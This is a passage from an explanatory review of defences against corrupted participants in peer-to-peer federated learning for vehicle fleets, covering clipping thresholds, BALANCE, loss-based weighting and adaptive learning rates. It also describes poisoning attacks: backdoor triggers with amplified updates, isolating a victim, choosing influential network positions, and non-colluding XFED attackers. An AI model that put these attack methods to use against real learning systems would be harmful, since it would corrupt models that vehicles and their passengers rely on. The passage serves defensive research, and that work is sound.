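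If γ is smaller than c√δ_max, the factor is greater than 1 and an exchange is not guaranteed to help. The tolerable corrupted weight therefore scales with the square of γ, so if agreement spreads half as fast, the network tolerates only a quarter as much corruption.

He and colleagues tested this on a peer-to-peer task in which participants only had to agree on a value, with no vehicles involved. Two older rules, the median and the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values before averaging), left large errors even when corrupted participants had little weight and the network was well connected. ClippedGossip did consistently better, and its error grew almost in proportion to δ_max/γ².

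When used for learning, the method also replaces each vehicle's latest gradient with momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. This smooths out the random noise in which a malicious vehicle could hide a small bias, but it can't remove the lasting differences between the gradients of a car in snow and those of a car in a dry city.

The weak point is the phrase "a suitable threshold". Gaucher and colleagues write the one behind the proof as

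$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j\ \text{honest}} W_{ij}\,\|x_i' - x_j'\|^2}$$

where b is the limit on the weight of corrupted neighbours. In the example, the honest distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, so the threshold is about 2.0 and the vehicle moves to 1.8. But the sum runs over honest neighbours only, so the vehicle has to know already who is honest. If it mistook the snow car for the liar, the threshold would be about 9, the liar's value would get through unclipped, and the vehicle would land on 3.2, the same as with no defence.

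In their experiments, He and colleagues used a practical substitute that counts a vehicle's nearest neighbours as the honest ones. Gaucher and colleagues point out that no theory supports it.

### A threshold from the distances themselves

The repair is a rule called CG+ in the first version of the paper and CS₊ in the later one. If every link has the same weight and a vehicle expects at most b corrupted neighbours, it sorts its distances to all its neighbours and uses the 2b-th largest as the threshold. It needs no knowledge of which neighbours are corrupted. With b = 1, the threshold is the second-largest distance, and one round for all four honest vehicles in the example looks like this:

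| Vehicle's value | Distances, largest first | Threshold | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1, 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.0 | 9.0, 2.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 1.1 | 8.9, 1.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.80 |
| 3.0 | 7.0, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.22 |

The average squared distance from the honest mean of 1.5 falls from 0.755 to about 0.197. The honest vehicles' values are closer together in the next round, so the threshold drops to 0.42, then to 0.084 in the round after. The liar keeps sending 10, but its influence shrinks as the honest values converge, and they settle at about 2.01, which is 0.51 above the honest mean. With a fixed threshold of 1.25, they would have drifted to 10.

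The factor of 2 in 2b ties the influence of corrupted neighbours to the disagreement among honest ones. Of the 2b largest distances, at most b belong to corrupted neighbours, so at least b honest neighbours are at or beyond the threshold. A corrupted neighbour can never have more influence than an honest neighbour at that distance. When the honest vehicles all agree, the threshold is zero.

The proofs depend on how b compares with μ₂, the measure from the previous section of how hard the honest network is to cut in two. Gaucher and colleagues put several rules through the same analysis:

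| Rule | Can a vehicle compute it? | Guarantee holds if | Corrupted share if all vehicles hear each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at the b-th largest honest distance | No | 2b < μ₂ | under 1/3 |
| CG+: clip at the 2b-th largest distance | Yes, given b | 4b < μ₂ | under 1/5 |
| ClippedGossip with its theoretical threshold | No | 8b < μ₂ | under 1/9 |
| Drop the b most distant models | Yes, given b | 8b < μ₂ | under 1/9 |

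The first row shows that clipping can reach the limit that no algorithm can beat. CG+ falls short of that limit because it lacks information about who is honest, and whether any computable rule can close the gap is an open question. The first version of the paper claimed a breakdown point within a small constant of the best possible, but the later version claims only a near-optimal one, a factor of two away. The guarantee doesn't quite cover the example above, because one liar among five is exactly on the one-fifth boundary.

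Clipping a suspicious model can be safer than dropping it, as the last row suggests, because clipping makes it harder for a liar to get an honest neighbour excluded. Suppose the liar in the example sends −0.9, which is 1.9 away from the vehicle at 1.0 and slightly closer than the snow car's model. A vehicle that drops the most distant model excludes the snow car and moves down to 0.62. With CG+, it clips both differences to 1.9, so they cancel and it stays at 1.0.

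It also matters that each vehicle clips the differences between the models it receives and its own. Gaucher and colleagues explain that applying a robust average directly to the received models gives a biased estimate in a sparse network when honest participants differ, because each neighbourhood has its own average.

Besides b, a vehicle needs a weight for each of its links. Two neighbours tell each other how many neighbours they have, and each sets the weight of their shared link to 1 divided by one more than the larger count. A corrupted car can lie about its count, but it can't raise its weight above 1 divided by one more than the honest car's own count. This method suits vehicles because they have no map of the whole network, and it doesn't need one.

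Gaucher and colleagues tested these rules with the digit experiments from the previous section and similar ones on CIFAR-10 photographs. They designed their attacks more carefully than many such studies do. For every victim, the simulated attacker searched for the size of distortion that moved that victim's result furthest from the honest one. Against a cruder attack, a rule that drops distant models can look perfect because it discards the attacker's models. CG+ held up well even against a new attack designed to split a sparse network in two, which did more damage to ClippedGossip and to the rule that drops distant models. However, only the tests of plain averaging used more than one random seed.

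The same researchers derived a related method, EdgeClippedGossip, from a different mathematical starting point. Gaucher and colleagues also describe its clipping rules as practical and backed by theory.

### Clipping at a server

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, reached a similar threshold for a different setting. Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), assumes a trusted server that receives a gradient from every participant. The server clips the gradients before passing them to a robust aggregation rule, such as a trimmed mean. ARC measures each gradient's distance from zero, while CG+ measures the distance between two models.

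If there are n participants and the server wants to tolerate f corrupted ones, it computes

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It then shortens the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest. With 15 participants and f = 3, k is 4, so the server cuts the four longest gradients to the length of the fifth. At least two of those five come from honest participants, so no corrupted gradient ends up longer than an honest one.

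Allouah and colleagues also prove that a robust rule stops being robust if gradients are first clipped at any fixed length. They call a rule robust if, for any choice of n − f participants, the squared distance between its output and those participants' average gradient is at most a constant κ times the spread of their gradients. Suppose the fixed length is 1 and all 15 participants report a gradient of 2. The spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 2. But the server first shortens every gradient to 1, so the rule returns 1. This violates the definition however large κ is, because the spread it multiplies is zero.

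ARC passes this test because it has nothing to shorten when the gradients are equal. In general, it preserves robustness but can make the robustness constant up to three times larger, which weakens the worst-case guarantee. Accuracy still improved in the experiments, which the researchers attribute to capping corrupted gradients at the length of an honest one. If the honest gradients are not too large when training starts, the error can fall below the usual floor for participants with different data.

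ARC still reduces an unusual participant's influence. If nine honest cars report a gradient of 1 and an honest car on ice reports −9, the average is zero and the model should not change. A server set to tolerate one corrupted participant in ten will shorten the −9 to −1. The average then becomes 0.8, so even plain averaging after clipping would move the model away from what the car on ice needs.

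Fixed thresholds proved fragile in the experiments. Fifteen participants, three or four of them corrupted, trained with a server to recognise handwritten digits, and the researchers tried fixed thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. When participants had very different data and three were corrupted, 2 worked best. When the data differed even more, 20 did much better than 2. With four corrupted participants, accuracy at 2 dropped below 50%. A threshold of 2 worked against an attack that reversed gradients, but training collapsed under one that swapped labels. ARC matched or beat the best fixed threshold in every configuration.

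These scores somewhat overstate how well all the methods would work in practice. For each attack, the researchers recorded the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, then reported the lowest of these across five attacks. A real fleet under attack wouldn't know when to stop training to keep its highest accuracy.

ARC's proof doesn't directly apply to peer-to-peer learning because ARC uses a server to compare gradients that all participants computed from the same model. In peer-to-peer learning, each vehicle computes gradients from its own model and receives messages only from its neighbours.

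### A radius that follows a schedule

CG+ and ARC both need a limit on the number of corrupted participants. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, wanted to avoid that. In BALANCE, their peer-to-peer defence, a vehicle uses its own model as the reference and accepts a neighbour's model only if

$$\|x_i' - x_j'\| \le a\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|x_i'\|$$

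Here t is the current round, T is the total number of rounds, a sets the starting radius and κ sets how fast the radius shrinks. The vehicle averages the models it accepts and blends the average with its own model. In the experiments, a was 0.3 and κ was 1, so the radius shrank from 30% of the length of the vehicle's own model to about 11%. The vehicle's own model had a weight of α = 0.5 in the blend.

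The radius follows a schedule scaled by the size of the vehicle's own model. It doesn't depend on how far apart the honest neighbours are, so BALANCE adapts less than CG+. In the running example, the vehicle at 1.0 starts with a radius of 0.3, so it accepts 0.9 and 1.1 and rejects both the liar and the snow car. The snow car has a radius of 0.9 and rejects everyone. The example exaggerates the problem by using a single parameter, because all participants in the study started from the same model by default, which keeps honest models relatively close. But the rule does not widen the radius when honest vehicles have good reason to differ.

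Fang and colleagues prove that each honest participant's model approaches a good solution, up to a remaining error, at the same rate as training without attackers. The proof assumes that the honest participants' data all come from the same distribution and that the honest network is connected. For neural networks, the result is a limit on the average squared gradient, which includes the term

$$\frac{4\,a\,(1-\alpha)\,G R}{\eta}$$

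where G is the largest possible gradient length, R is the largest possible model length and η is the learning rate. The term disappears when α = 1, which means ignoring all neighbours. The proof therefore limits the harm that neighbours can do, but doesn't show that exchanging models helps.

For the digit experiment, with η = 0.0003, the term is 2,000GR. The squared gradient can't exceed G² in any case, so the bound is informative only if the largest gradient is more than 2,000 times as long as the largest model. The experiments, rather than the theorem, therefore support the good results below.

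Those experiments were broader than most, though none involved vehicles. In the main one, 20 participants learned to recognise handwritten digits. Four were corrupted, and each participant had links to 10 others. About 80% of each participant's examples came from a single class, so the data differed greatly between participants. The table gives the error rate of the worst-performing honest participant, averaged over 10 runs.

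| Rule | No attack | Attack designed against trimmed mean | Attacker who knows BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Training alone gave an error of 0.29, so sharing clearly helped. BALANCE also did well on clothing images, photographs of faces, and movement data from 30 smartphone users, where the differences between participants were real. Its worst error barely changed when participants randomly missed some rounds, which is a little closer to conditions on the road.

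Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE withstood an attacker who knew the defence, even when 80% of participants were corrupted. This is consistent with the one-third limit in the previous section, which applies to averaging honest values that could be anything. Here, a participant's own model is already good evidence of what an honest neighbour would send.

The comparison with ClippedGossip is less reliable. ClippedGossip had an error of 0.91 under several attacks in these tests, but Fang and colleagues describe it as shrinking each received model until its norm is no larger than that of the receiver's own model. The actual method shrinks the difference between the two models. If they ran the baseline as described, the result is weak evidence of how ClippedGossip performs.

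The constants also have to be chosen. Honest participants accepted corrupted models when a was too large and rejected each other when κ was too large.

### Testing a neighbour's model on one's own data

Distance is only a rough guide to whether a model is any good. A vehicle can instead run each neighbour's model on its own data and see how well it does. Bhowmick and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Resilient Peer-to-peer Learning based on Adaptive Aggregation*, set the weights this way:

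$$W_{ij} = \frac{1/r_i(x_j')}{\sum_{p} 1/r_i(x_p')}$$

where r_i(x_j') is the error, or loss, of vehicle j's model on vehicle i's data. The sum covers only models that do at least as well as the vehicle's own, and the rest get no weight. If the vehicle's own model has a loss of 0.4 and its neighbours' models have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 4, the vehicle keeps its own and the first two. Their weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A vehicle needs no limit on the number of corrupted neighbours, but it has to evaluate every model it receives in every round.

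The guarantee holds for any number of corrupted neighbours. Each honest participant's loss on its own data comes within a fixed distance of the best possible, and a smaller learning rate makes that distance smaller. The guarantee mainly requires participants to start close to a good solution, in a region where the loss is shaped like a bowl. There, the loss of a weighted average of models is never higher than the weighted average of their losses. Since a vehicle accepts only models at least as good as its own, blending them in can't make its model worse on its own data.

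The argument has two limits. First, it requires all the accepted models to lie in the same bowl. A neural network's loss can have many bowls, and blending two good models from different ones can produce a bad model. A corrupted neighbour could start from a different point than the honest vehicles. Second, the guarantee covers only the vehicle's own data. In the example, the model with a loss of 0.8 might be the snow car's, which does badly on dry roads but contains what the vehicle will need in January. A backdoored model, however, does well on ordinary images and would get a high weight.

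Bhowmick and Koutsoukos tested the method on three peer-to-peer tasks, none involving vehicles, and measured the accuracy of the worst honest participant. Thirty participants, 13 of them corrupted, learned to recognise human activities from sensor data. Ten participants, 3 of them corrupted, learned to recognise digits, each with examples of only two of the ten digits. Another ten, again with 3 corrupted, learned to detect spam. The method performed best under all four attacks, although two simple median-like rules did about as well on the digits. On the activity task, under an attack whose small changes add up over time, learning failed completely with every other rule. The attacks did not include backdoors or updates shaped to score well on a victim's data.

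### Turning down the learning rate

All of these methods change how a vehicle treats what it receives. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, instead change how much each participant learns from its own data. The method is peer-to-peer and has two stages. First, the participants train normally, or with some other robust method, to get a rough common model. Then each one computes the gradient g_i of that model on its own data and multiplies its learning rate by

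$$\omega_i = e^{-\lambda \|g_i\|}$$

A vehicle whose data fit the common model has a small gradient and keeps most of its learning rate. A vehicle with a misaligned camera has a large gradient and nearly stops learning from its own data, though it still averages its neighbours' models. With λ = 5, a gradient of length 0.1 leaves 61% of the learning rate and a gradient of length 2 leaves less than 0.01%. Setting λ too low leaves bad data with too much influence, while setting it too high suppresses good data as well. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, testing several values on data held back from training.

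Under the right conditions, the final model is as accurate in the long run as one trained only on the good participants' data. One condition is that the rough common model is already reasonably accurate. Ordinary training produces such a model only if the share of bad participants shrinks towards zero as the network grows. With a robust method in the first stage, the theory allows any share below half, provided the method brings the good participants' models close enough to the truth and to one another.

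The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that every participant follows the procedure and that only its data may be wrong. Each participant lowers its own learning rate, so the proof doesn't cover a hacked car that skips this step or sends an arbitrary model. The method therefore suits failing sensors and some data poisoning, but not model poisoning.

It handles differences between honest participants better than BALANCE's proof does, but it requires the right answer for a given input to be the same everywhere. Participants may still see different inputs. For example, if a model that predicts stopping distance takes the state of the road surface as an input, a car on ice and a car on dry asphalt can both be right. If its only input is speed, the right answer for the same speed differs between the two surfaces, and the method will treat the car on ice as faulty.

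In simulations, 100 participants with 100 examples each fitted a linear model with 50 parameters. As the share of participants with corrupted data grew, error rose sharply for every method except the adaptive one. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with 50 participants and swapped labels, the adaptive method came close to the accuracy of training on good data alone. It beat ClippedGossip, among other methods, but the comparison covers only corrupted data, and ClippedGossip also protects against participants who send arbitrary models.

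### What "adaptive" means in each case

The word "adaptive" covers quite different things in these papers.

| Method | What changes | What it responds to | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClippedGossip, as proved | Clipping threshold | Distances to honest neighbours | The vehicle knows who is honest |
| CG+ | Clipping threshold | Distances to all neighbours | A correct limit on corrupted neighbours |
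| Adaptive Robust Clipping | Clipping threshold | Lengths of all gradients | A trusted server and a correct limit on corrupted participants |
| BALANCE | Acceptance radius | Round number and size of own model | Honest vehicles have the same kind of data |
| Loss-based aggregation | Neighbours' weights | Loss on own data | A start near a good solution |
| Adaptive learning rates | Own learning rate | Gradient on own data | Everyone follows the procedure, and the same input has the same right answer everywhere |

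CG+ and Adaptive Robust Clipping adjust their thresholds to the updates that arrive, loosening them when honest vehicles disagree and tightening them when they agree. Attackers can therefore influence the threshold by sending corrupted updates, but the way it is chosen keeps their effect within the range of honest disagreement. BALANCE prevents attackers from moving its radius directly, but it also prevents honest vehicles with something new to report from doing so. With loss-based weights, a vehicle relies on evidence that attackers can't alter from outside, but that evidence covers only the roads the vehicle has driven.

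Honest vehicles in a fleet will almost certainly have different kinds of data, since they share models precisely because they have driven in different places. BALANCE's proof assumes that they have the same kind of data, so it doesn't apply to such a fleet, although its results on uneven data suggest that the method can tolerate moderate differences. CG+ fits a fleet better because its proof allows honest data to differ, but with a larger remaining error.

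CG+'s limit b on the number of corrupted neighbours is the next most doubtful assumption, because a car can't check it from the updates it receives. If b is too low, corrupted neighbours can set the threshold themselves. If 2b exceeds the number of neighbours, as it easily could on a country road, there is no 2b-th largest distance to use. The car would then have to ignore its neighbours or use a lower limit that it has no reason to trust.

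## Attack experiments on standard datasets

Experiments measure how much damage a particular attack does, how fast it spreads and which networks it harms most, while proofs describe the worst that an attacker could do under stated conditions. Most of the experiments in this section use handwritten digits, pictures of clothing or small photographs, and none involves a vehicle.

### A backdoor from three participants in sixty

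In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) ran 60 participants as separate programs on one machine and gave an attacker control of three of them, or 5%. Each participant had 5,200 pictures of handwritten digits and averaged its neighbours' updates with its own, without any defence. The three corrupted participants added a trigger pattern to half of their pictures, gave those pictures the same wrong label, and multiplied their updates by ten before sending them.

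The researchers compared three kinds of network:

| Network | Links | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 166 | 5.5 |
| Small-world (tight clusters with a few long-distance links) | 360 | 12 |
| Scale-free (a few hubs with very many links) | 576 | 19.2 |

In all three networks, the backdoor worked on 99% of pictures with the trigger within 200 rounds, while accuracy on clean pictures was at least 95%. The scale-free network was the most vulnerable. Syros and colleagues attribute this to its hubs, but it also had more than three times as many links as the random network, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

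They also tried five ways of choosing the three participants. One was random, and the others used measures of a participant's position in the network, such as its number of neighbours, how much it connects separate clusters, or its PageRank, a score first devised for ranking web pages. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy, these three measures made the backdoor about twice as successful as random choice did. By 97% accuracy, the attack was highly successful with every method. Choosing well-positioned participants therefore made the backdoor spread faster but had little effect on its final success rate. An attacker who could see and choose from only 12 of the 60 participants still reached a 98% success rate.

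An attacker might also disrupt the links between honest participants to give its own updates more weight among those that arrive. Syros and colleagues suggest this, but they simulated random failures, in which each participant missed the updates of two, four or six neighbours. The missing updates generally helped the attacker while accuracy was 80% to 90%, but not once it reached 95%. An attacker who chose which links to jam might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

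Distributing the digits unevenly among participants also helped the attacker, because fewer honest participants had enough correctly labelled examples of each digit to counteract the magnified updates. The attack also worked on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Three of the 30 participants were corrupted and altered only 0.5% of their training pictures, but the backdoor worked almost every time after 100 rounds.

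Two standard defences did badly against six corrupted participants in the small-world network. With a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest value, attack success stayed at 100%. This is a weak test of trimming, because honest participants had about one corrupted neighbour on average, so many must have had two or more. Clipping every update to the same size reduced attack success to 40% at best, with a large loss of accuracy.

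Syros and colleagues then clipped neighbours' updates to a tenth of the size limit for a participant's own. Attack success fell to zero, and accuracy on clean pictures was 96%. But they found the two limits by trial and error, and on the photographs they had to leave clipping off for about the first 50 rounds, until the models had reached a common starting point. They did not test an attacker who knows the defence.

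### Does removing the server make attacks easier?

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* that peer-to-peer learning is always less robust than federated learning against corrupted participants, because an attacker among peers has several powers that a central server would remove. Advocates of peer-to-peer learning often describe it as more robust because it has no central machine to attack.

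In a peer-to-peer network, an attacker can send different updates to different neighbours. Suppose an attacker controls one car and wants two honest cars to end up at 2, where each honest car averages four values. The first has 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 from honest cars, including itself, so the attacker sends it 5. The second has 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, so the attacker sends it 2.9. Both averages are then 2. With a server, the attacker could send only one value, and every car would receive the same result.

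The same power lets an attacker isolate one victim. Suppose the victim is the second car, whose own value is 1.0, and the 3.0 comes from a car that has driven in snow. If the attacker sends −1.1, the average is exactly 1.0, so the victim learns nothing from the other cars. The attacker sends those cars an average that leaves the victim out, so they keep training almost as if it had left.

Both attacks require the attacker to know what the victim's other neighbours are sending. Peers exchange individual models, so an attacker can see each neighbour's model, whereas a server sends back only the combined result. A participant also has more influence over a peer with four neighbours than over a server that averages hundreds of updates.

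Raynal and colleagues tested the attacks on ClippedGossip, the clipping method of He and colleagues. Eight honest users and one corrupted user learned to recognise digits, and each had data for only a few digits. The users were connected either in a torus, where each had four neighbours, or in a dumbbell, where a single honest user connected two groups. The researchers used both a fixed clipping threshold and the theoretical one, which requires knowing who is honest. The table gives accuracy after 300 rounds.

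| Network and threshold | No attack | Attacker imposes its own model | Isolated victim | Other users during isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, theoretical | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus, fixed | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, theoretical | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell, fixed | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

The imposed model had every parameter set to zero, so its 9.8% accuracy is what guessing would give. The attack replaced every participant's model within 150 rounds.

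The theoretical threshold failed faster than the fixed one. Early in training, it rose to as much as 1,000 times its normal value, because it depends on the distances between honest models and the attack drove those models apart. An attacker may be able to loosen any threshold set from such distances by first creating disagreement among honest participants.

Gaucher and colleagues assume an attacker with the same powers, yet prove that communication in sparse networks helps if the honest network is well enough connected. Raynal and colleagues say their experiment met all of ClippedGossip's assumptions, but neither of their networks meets this later condition.

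The attacks don't contradict the theory in the section on proofs, because neither the torus nor the dumbbell is connected enough for its guarantees to apply. Each honest user has at most one corrupted neighbour, so b is 1, and any guarantee stated in terms of b and μ₂, the honest network's connectivity, needs μ₂ to be greater than 2. The torus has a μ₂ of exactly 2, and the dumbbell's is at most 1 because removing one honest user would split the honest network in two. The attacks do show that a system can fail completely when the guarantees don't apply.

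If all nine users were linked to each other, μ₂ would be 8, and the guarantee would cover the practical rule CS₊ (the later name for CG+). One exchange would then at least halve the honest models' average squared distance from their original mean. Over many exchanges with no training in between, the guarantee is weaker and only limits the squared shift in the honest mean to eight times the initial spread.

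Raynal and colleagues found something similar when they connected every user to every other. In their milder attack, the corrupted user returned slightly noisy copies of what it received. With plain averaging, the peers did worse than users with a server. With ClippedGossip or another robust rule, accuracy stayed above 75%, very close to the result with a server. Both robust rules failed in a ring, where each user had only two neighbours.

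So the argument is strong for sparse networks and much weaker for dense ones. A server can run any rule a peer can, and it sees every update, so an honest server should do at least as well as a peer. But the comparison assumes the server is honest. A fleet has to weigh the risk of a hacked server, which these experiments don't measure, against the extra exposure of each vehicle. Linking every vehicle to every other isn't a practical fix either, because a large fleet would have to send too many messages.

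The argument also concerns peers that train separately and then blend their models. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that the fundamental difference between centralised and decentralised designs is the training protocol, and that peers can jointly solve a single optimisation problem instead of training separately. Results for blending may not apply to such methods.

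Short-range radio would help an attacker because a corrupted car driving beside its victim may receive most of the same messages, unless they are encrypted. But every car in range receives the same broadcast, so the attacker would need separate links to send different values to different neighbours.

### Where the attacker sits

Many tests of defences place the corrupted participants at random or wherever is convenient, so a defence can look good simply because the attackers were poorly placed.

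*The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (2023) introduced MaxSpAN-FL, a method that spreads corrupted participants out so that the areas they influence overlap as little as possible. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) set out four placement strategies for comparison: random, by centrality, by distance, and by a combination of centrality and distance.

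Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, calculate influence from the averaging weights themselves. Their measure adds up how much of the corrupted participants' values reaches the honest ones over T rounds:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i \in H}\ \sum_{k \in B} (W^t)_{ik}$$

H is the set of honest participants, B is the set of corrupted ones, and W is the matrix of averaging weights. In the line of four vehicles from the first section, the corrupted vehicle, M, stood at one end, where its score over three rounds is 0.43. If M swapped places with A, its score would be 0.68, because it would have honest neighbours on both sides.

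The measure scores the corrupted participants as a group. Two hubs with the same neighbours may reach fewer honest participants than two less connected participants that are far apart. Counting each participant's neighbours separately does not account for this overlap.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested it with 50 participants, 5 of them corrupted, training a digit recogniser over 30 rounds with plain averaging. They kept the average number of neighbours between about four and five in all six kinds of network, so differences in density explain much less here than in the comparison by Syros and colleagues. The table gives the backdoor's success rate among honest participants in four of these networks, averaged over five runs.

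| Network | Random | Most neighbours | MaxSpAN-FL | Highest influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
| Small core, large periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Ring of tight groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Linked only to those nearby | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

The network in the last row most closely resembles vehicles with short-range radios. The researchers scattered participants over a square and linked those within a fixed distance of each other. Choosing the participants with the most neighbours did no better in this network than choosing at random, probably because they tend to cluster in one part of the square. The influence score worked well in every network, though the averages are uncertain by several percentage points, and by about ten in the scale-free network.

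The same pattern appeared when the corrupted participants added a large fixed error to their models instead of planting backdoors. In the network of nearby links, average accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when the corrupted participants were placed at random and by about 21 when they were those with the highest influence scores.

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE, the defence that accepts only models within a shrinking distance of a participant's own. They recreated two networks from its original evaluation, with 20 participants, 4 of them corrupted. With the corrupted participants in their original positions, a backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time in a random network and 16.0% in a ring. Moving them to the positions with the highest influence raised those figures to 99.8% and 82.4%.

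That is strong evidence that positions affect how strong a defence appears, but weaker evidence against BALANCE as its designers used it. Gabrielli and Tolomei started the acceptance radius at 150% of the length of a participant's own model and ended at about 91%, compared with 30% and 11% in the main experiments by Fang and colleagues. They also gave a participant's own model a weight of 0.25 in the blend instead of 0.5. Both changes let more of a corrupted model through, so a test with the original settings would be more informative.

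In all the placement experiments with full knowledge, the attacker has a complete map of a network that never changes. An attacker on the road would know less, but the experiment in which the attacker saw only a fifth of the network suggests that a partial map may be enough.

### Attackers who never communicate

Many published attacks have the corrupted participants share information and send nearly identical updates. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider this unrealistic for large systems, because keeping many hacked devices in contact takes a lot of resources and is easy to detect. In their attack, the devices may all carry the same malicious software, but they never exchange information. Each device trains normally, then shifts its update in a harmful direction. It uses the shared model's usual change between rounds to estimate how far it can shift the update without making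 it stand out.

The study tested federated learning with a central server throughout. The researchers used six datasets, including digits, photographs, shopping records and human movement, and usually corrupted 20% of participants. On handwritten digits, accuracy without an attack was about 95%. The stronger of two versions of the attack reduced it by 12 to 15 percentage points when the server combined updates using the median, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another. Against several more elaborate defences, the loss was around 80 points. Some of those defences failed when only 5% of participants were corrupted.

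The attack often did more damage than published attacks whose participants cooperate, so a defence can't rely on catching attackers by their communications. Cooperating attackers could still use the same method and improve on it.

One defence, FLTrust, held up consistently, losing at most 9 points in the main comparison. Its server computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset and judges the other updates against it. The dataset has to be representative. When the researchers skewed its mix of classes, accuracy on the shopping records fell from 74% to 62%.

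Nobody has shown that XFED works between peers. Its participants use successive versions of the server's model to estimate a safe distance, and peers have no such model. But a corrupted peer receives its neighbours' individual models, which should show it more directly how much honest models differ, so it might need less guesswork than it does with a server. To defend itself, a vehicle could imitate FLTrust by using its own data as the reference, but it might then reject models from cars that have driven in different places.

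### How far the results carry over to vehicles

Experiments like these are good for finding out why attacks work. Training on digits takes little compute, so researchers can move the attacker or add links while keeping the data and the attack the same. When a backdoor spreads well beyond its source under plain averaging, the averaging causes the spread, and a fleet that averages models the same way has the same weakness. Comparisons within one experiment are also useful, such as the finding that well-placed attackers spread a backdoor faster.

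The attack success rates don't transfer to vehicles, because they depend on how strongly the researchers amplified the attack, how long training lasted and how easy the task was. They also don't measure physical consequences. A car that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame may detect them in the next, or brake because of its radar, so a 99% success rate on pictures could mean many crashes or very few.

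The larger gap in the peer-to-peer experiments is the lack of movement. Corrupted participants kept the same positions throughout, and links changed only through random failures. A car that is a hub at a busy junction stops being one when it drives away, which could weaken an attack that depends on position. But a corrupted car could also reach groups of vehicles that rarely meet by driving across a city all day, or remain one victim's neighbour by following it. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

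## Self-tuning defences tested by experiment

Some defences combine several warning signs, such as how unusual an update is, how its sender behaved in earlier rounds, and whether the vehicle's own model is getting worse. These combinations are hard to analyse mathematically, so their designers support them mainly with experiments. The results cover only the attacks the designers tried and the harms they measured.

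### Learning loops and outlier detectors

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security (TAS-S), a British research project at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, produced two methods with autonomous vehicles in mind. PPFM deals with differences between honest participants' data, and RAFL deals with corrupted updates.

PPFM, which Yu, Lu and colleagues (2023) present in *PPFM*, is a form of meta-learning. The participants look for a shared starting point that each of them can quickly adapt to its own conditions, instead of one finished model. In an inner loop, each vehicle adapts the starting point to its own data. In an outer loop, vehicles with similar tasks improve the starting point so that the next adaptation works better. A common way to write the goal is

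$$\min_{\omega}\ \sum_i L_i\bigl(\omega - \eta\, g_i(\omega)\bigr)$$

where ω is the starting point, g_i(ω) is its gradient on vehicle i's data, η is the learning rate, and L_i is vehicle i's loss after one local step.

Suppose three cars in a dry city need a parameter set to 1, a car on ice needs it set to 10, and one local step covers half the remaining distance. From a shared average of 3.25, one step takes the dry cars to about 2.1 and the ice car to about 6.6, all still far from the values they need. PPFM groups similar data and runs a separate outer loop for each group, so the dry cars could start near 1 and the ice car near 10.

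Yu and colleagues report that PPFM, which is peer-to-peer, significantly improved accuracy on several datasets. But they designed it for uneven data, so those gains aren't evidence that it resists attacks. Grouping could even help an attacker. One corrupted car among 100 has 1% of the weight in a plain average, but 20% if it joins a group of four cars that drive on ice.

The security method in Yu, Lu and Suri's *RAFL* (2023) combines two detectors with a cautious way of averaging. The first detector uses fixed rules and, according to TAS-S's *Final Report* (2024), compares means and standard deviations in a matrix of rankings.

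An example with four participants, whose values for each parameter are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), shows why the average and standard deviation of the ranks are both useful. A corrupted participant that always sends a huge positive number has an average rank of 4, while the honest ones average 2. If it instead sends extreme values that are high for half the parameters and low for the other half, its average rank is 2.5, the same as everyone else's. But because its ranks are all 1s and 4s, their standard deviation is 1.5, compared with about 0.96 for the honest participants. Ranks ignore the size of the differences between values, however, so an honest car whose values are often the highest or lowest can fail the test even if the margin is narrow on every parameter.

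The second detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. It learns to rebuild the kinds of updates it has seen often. If it rebuilds an update badly, RAFL treats that update as suspicious.

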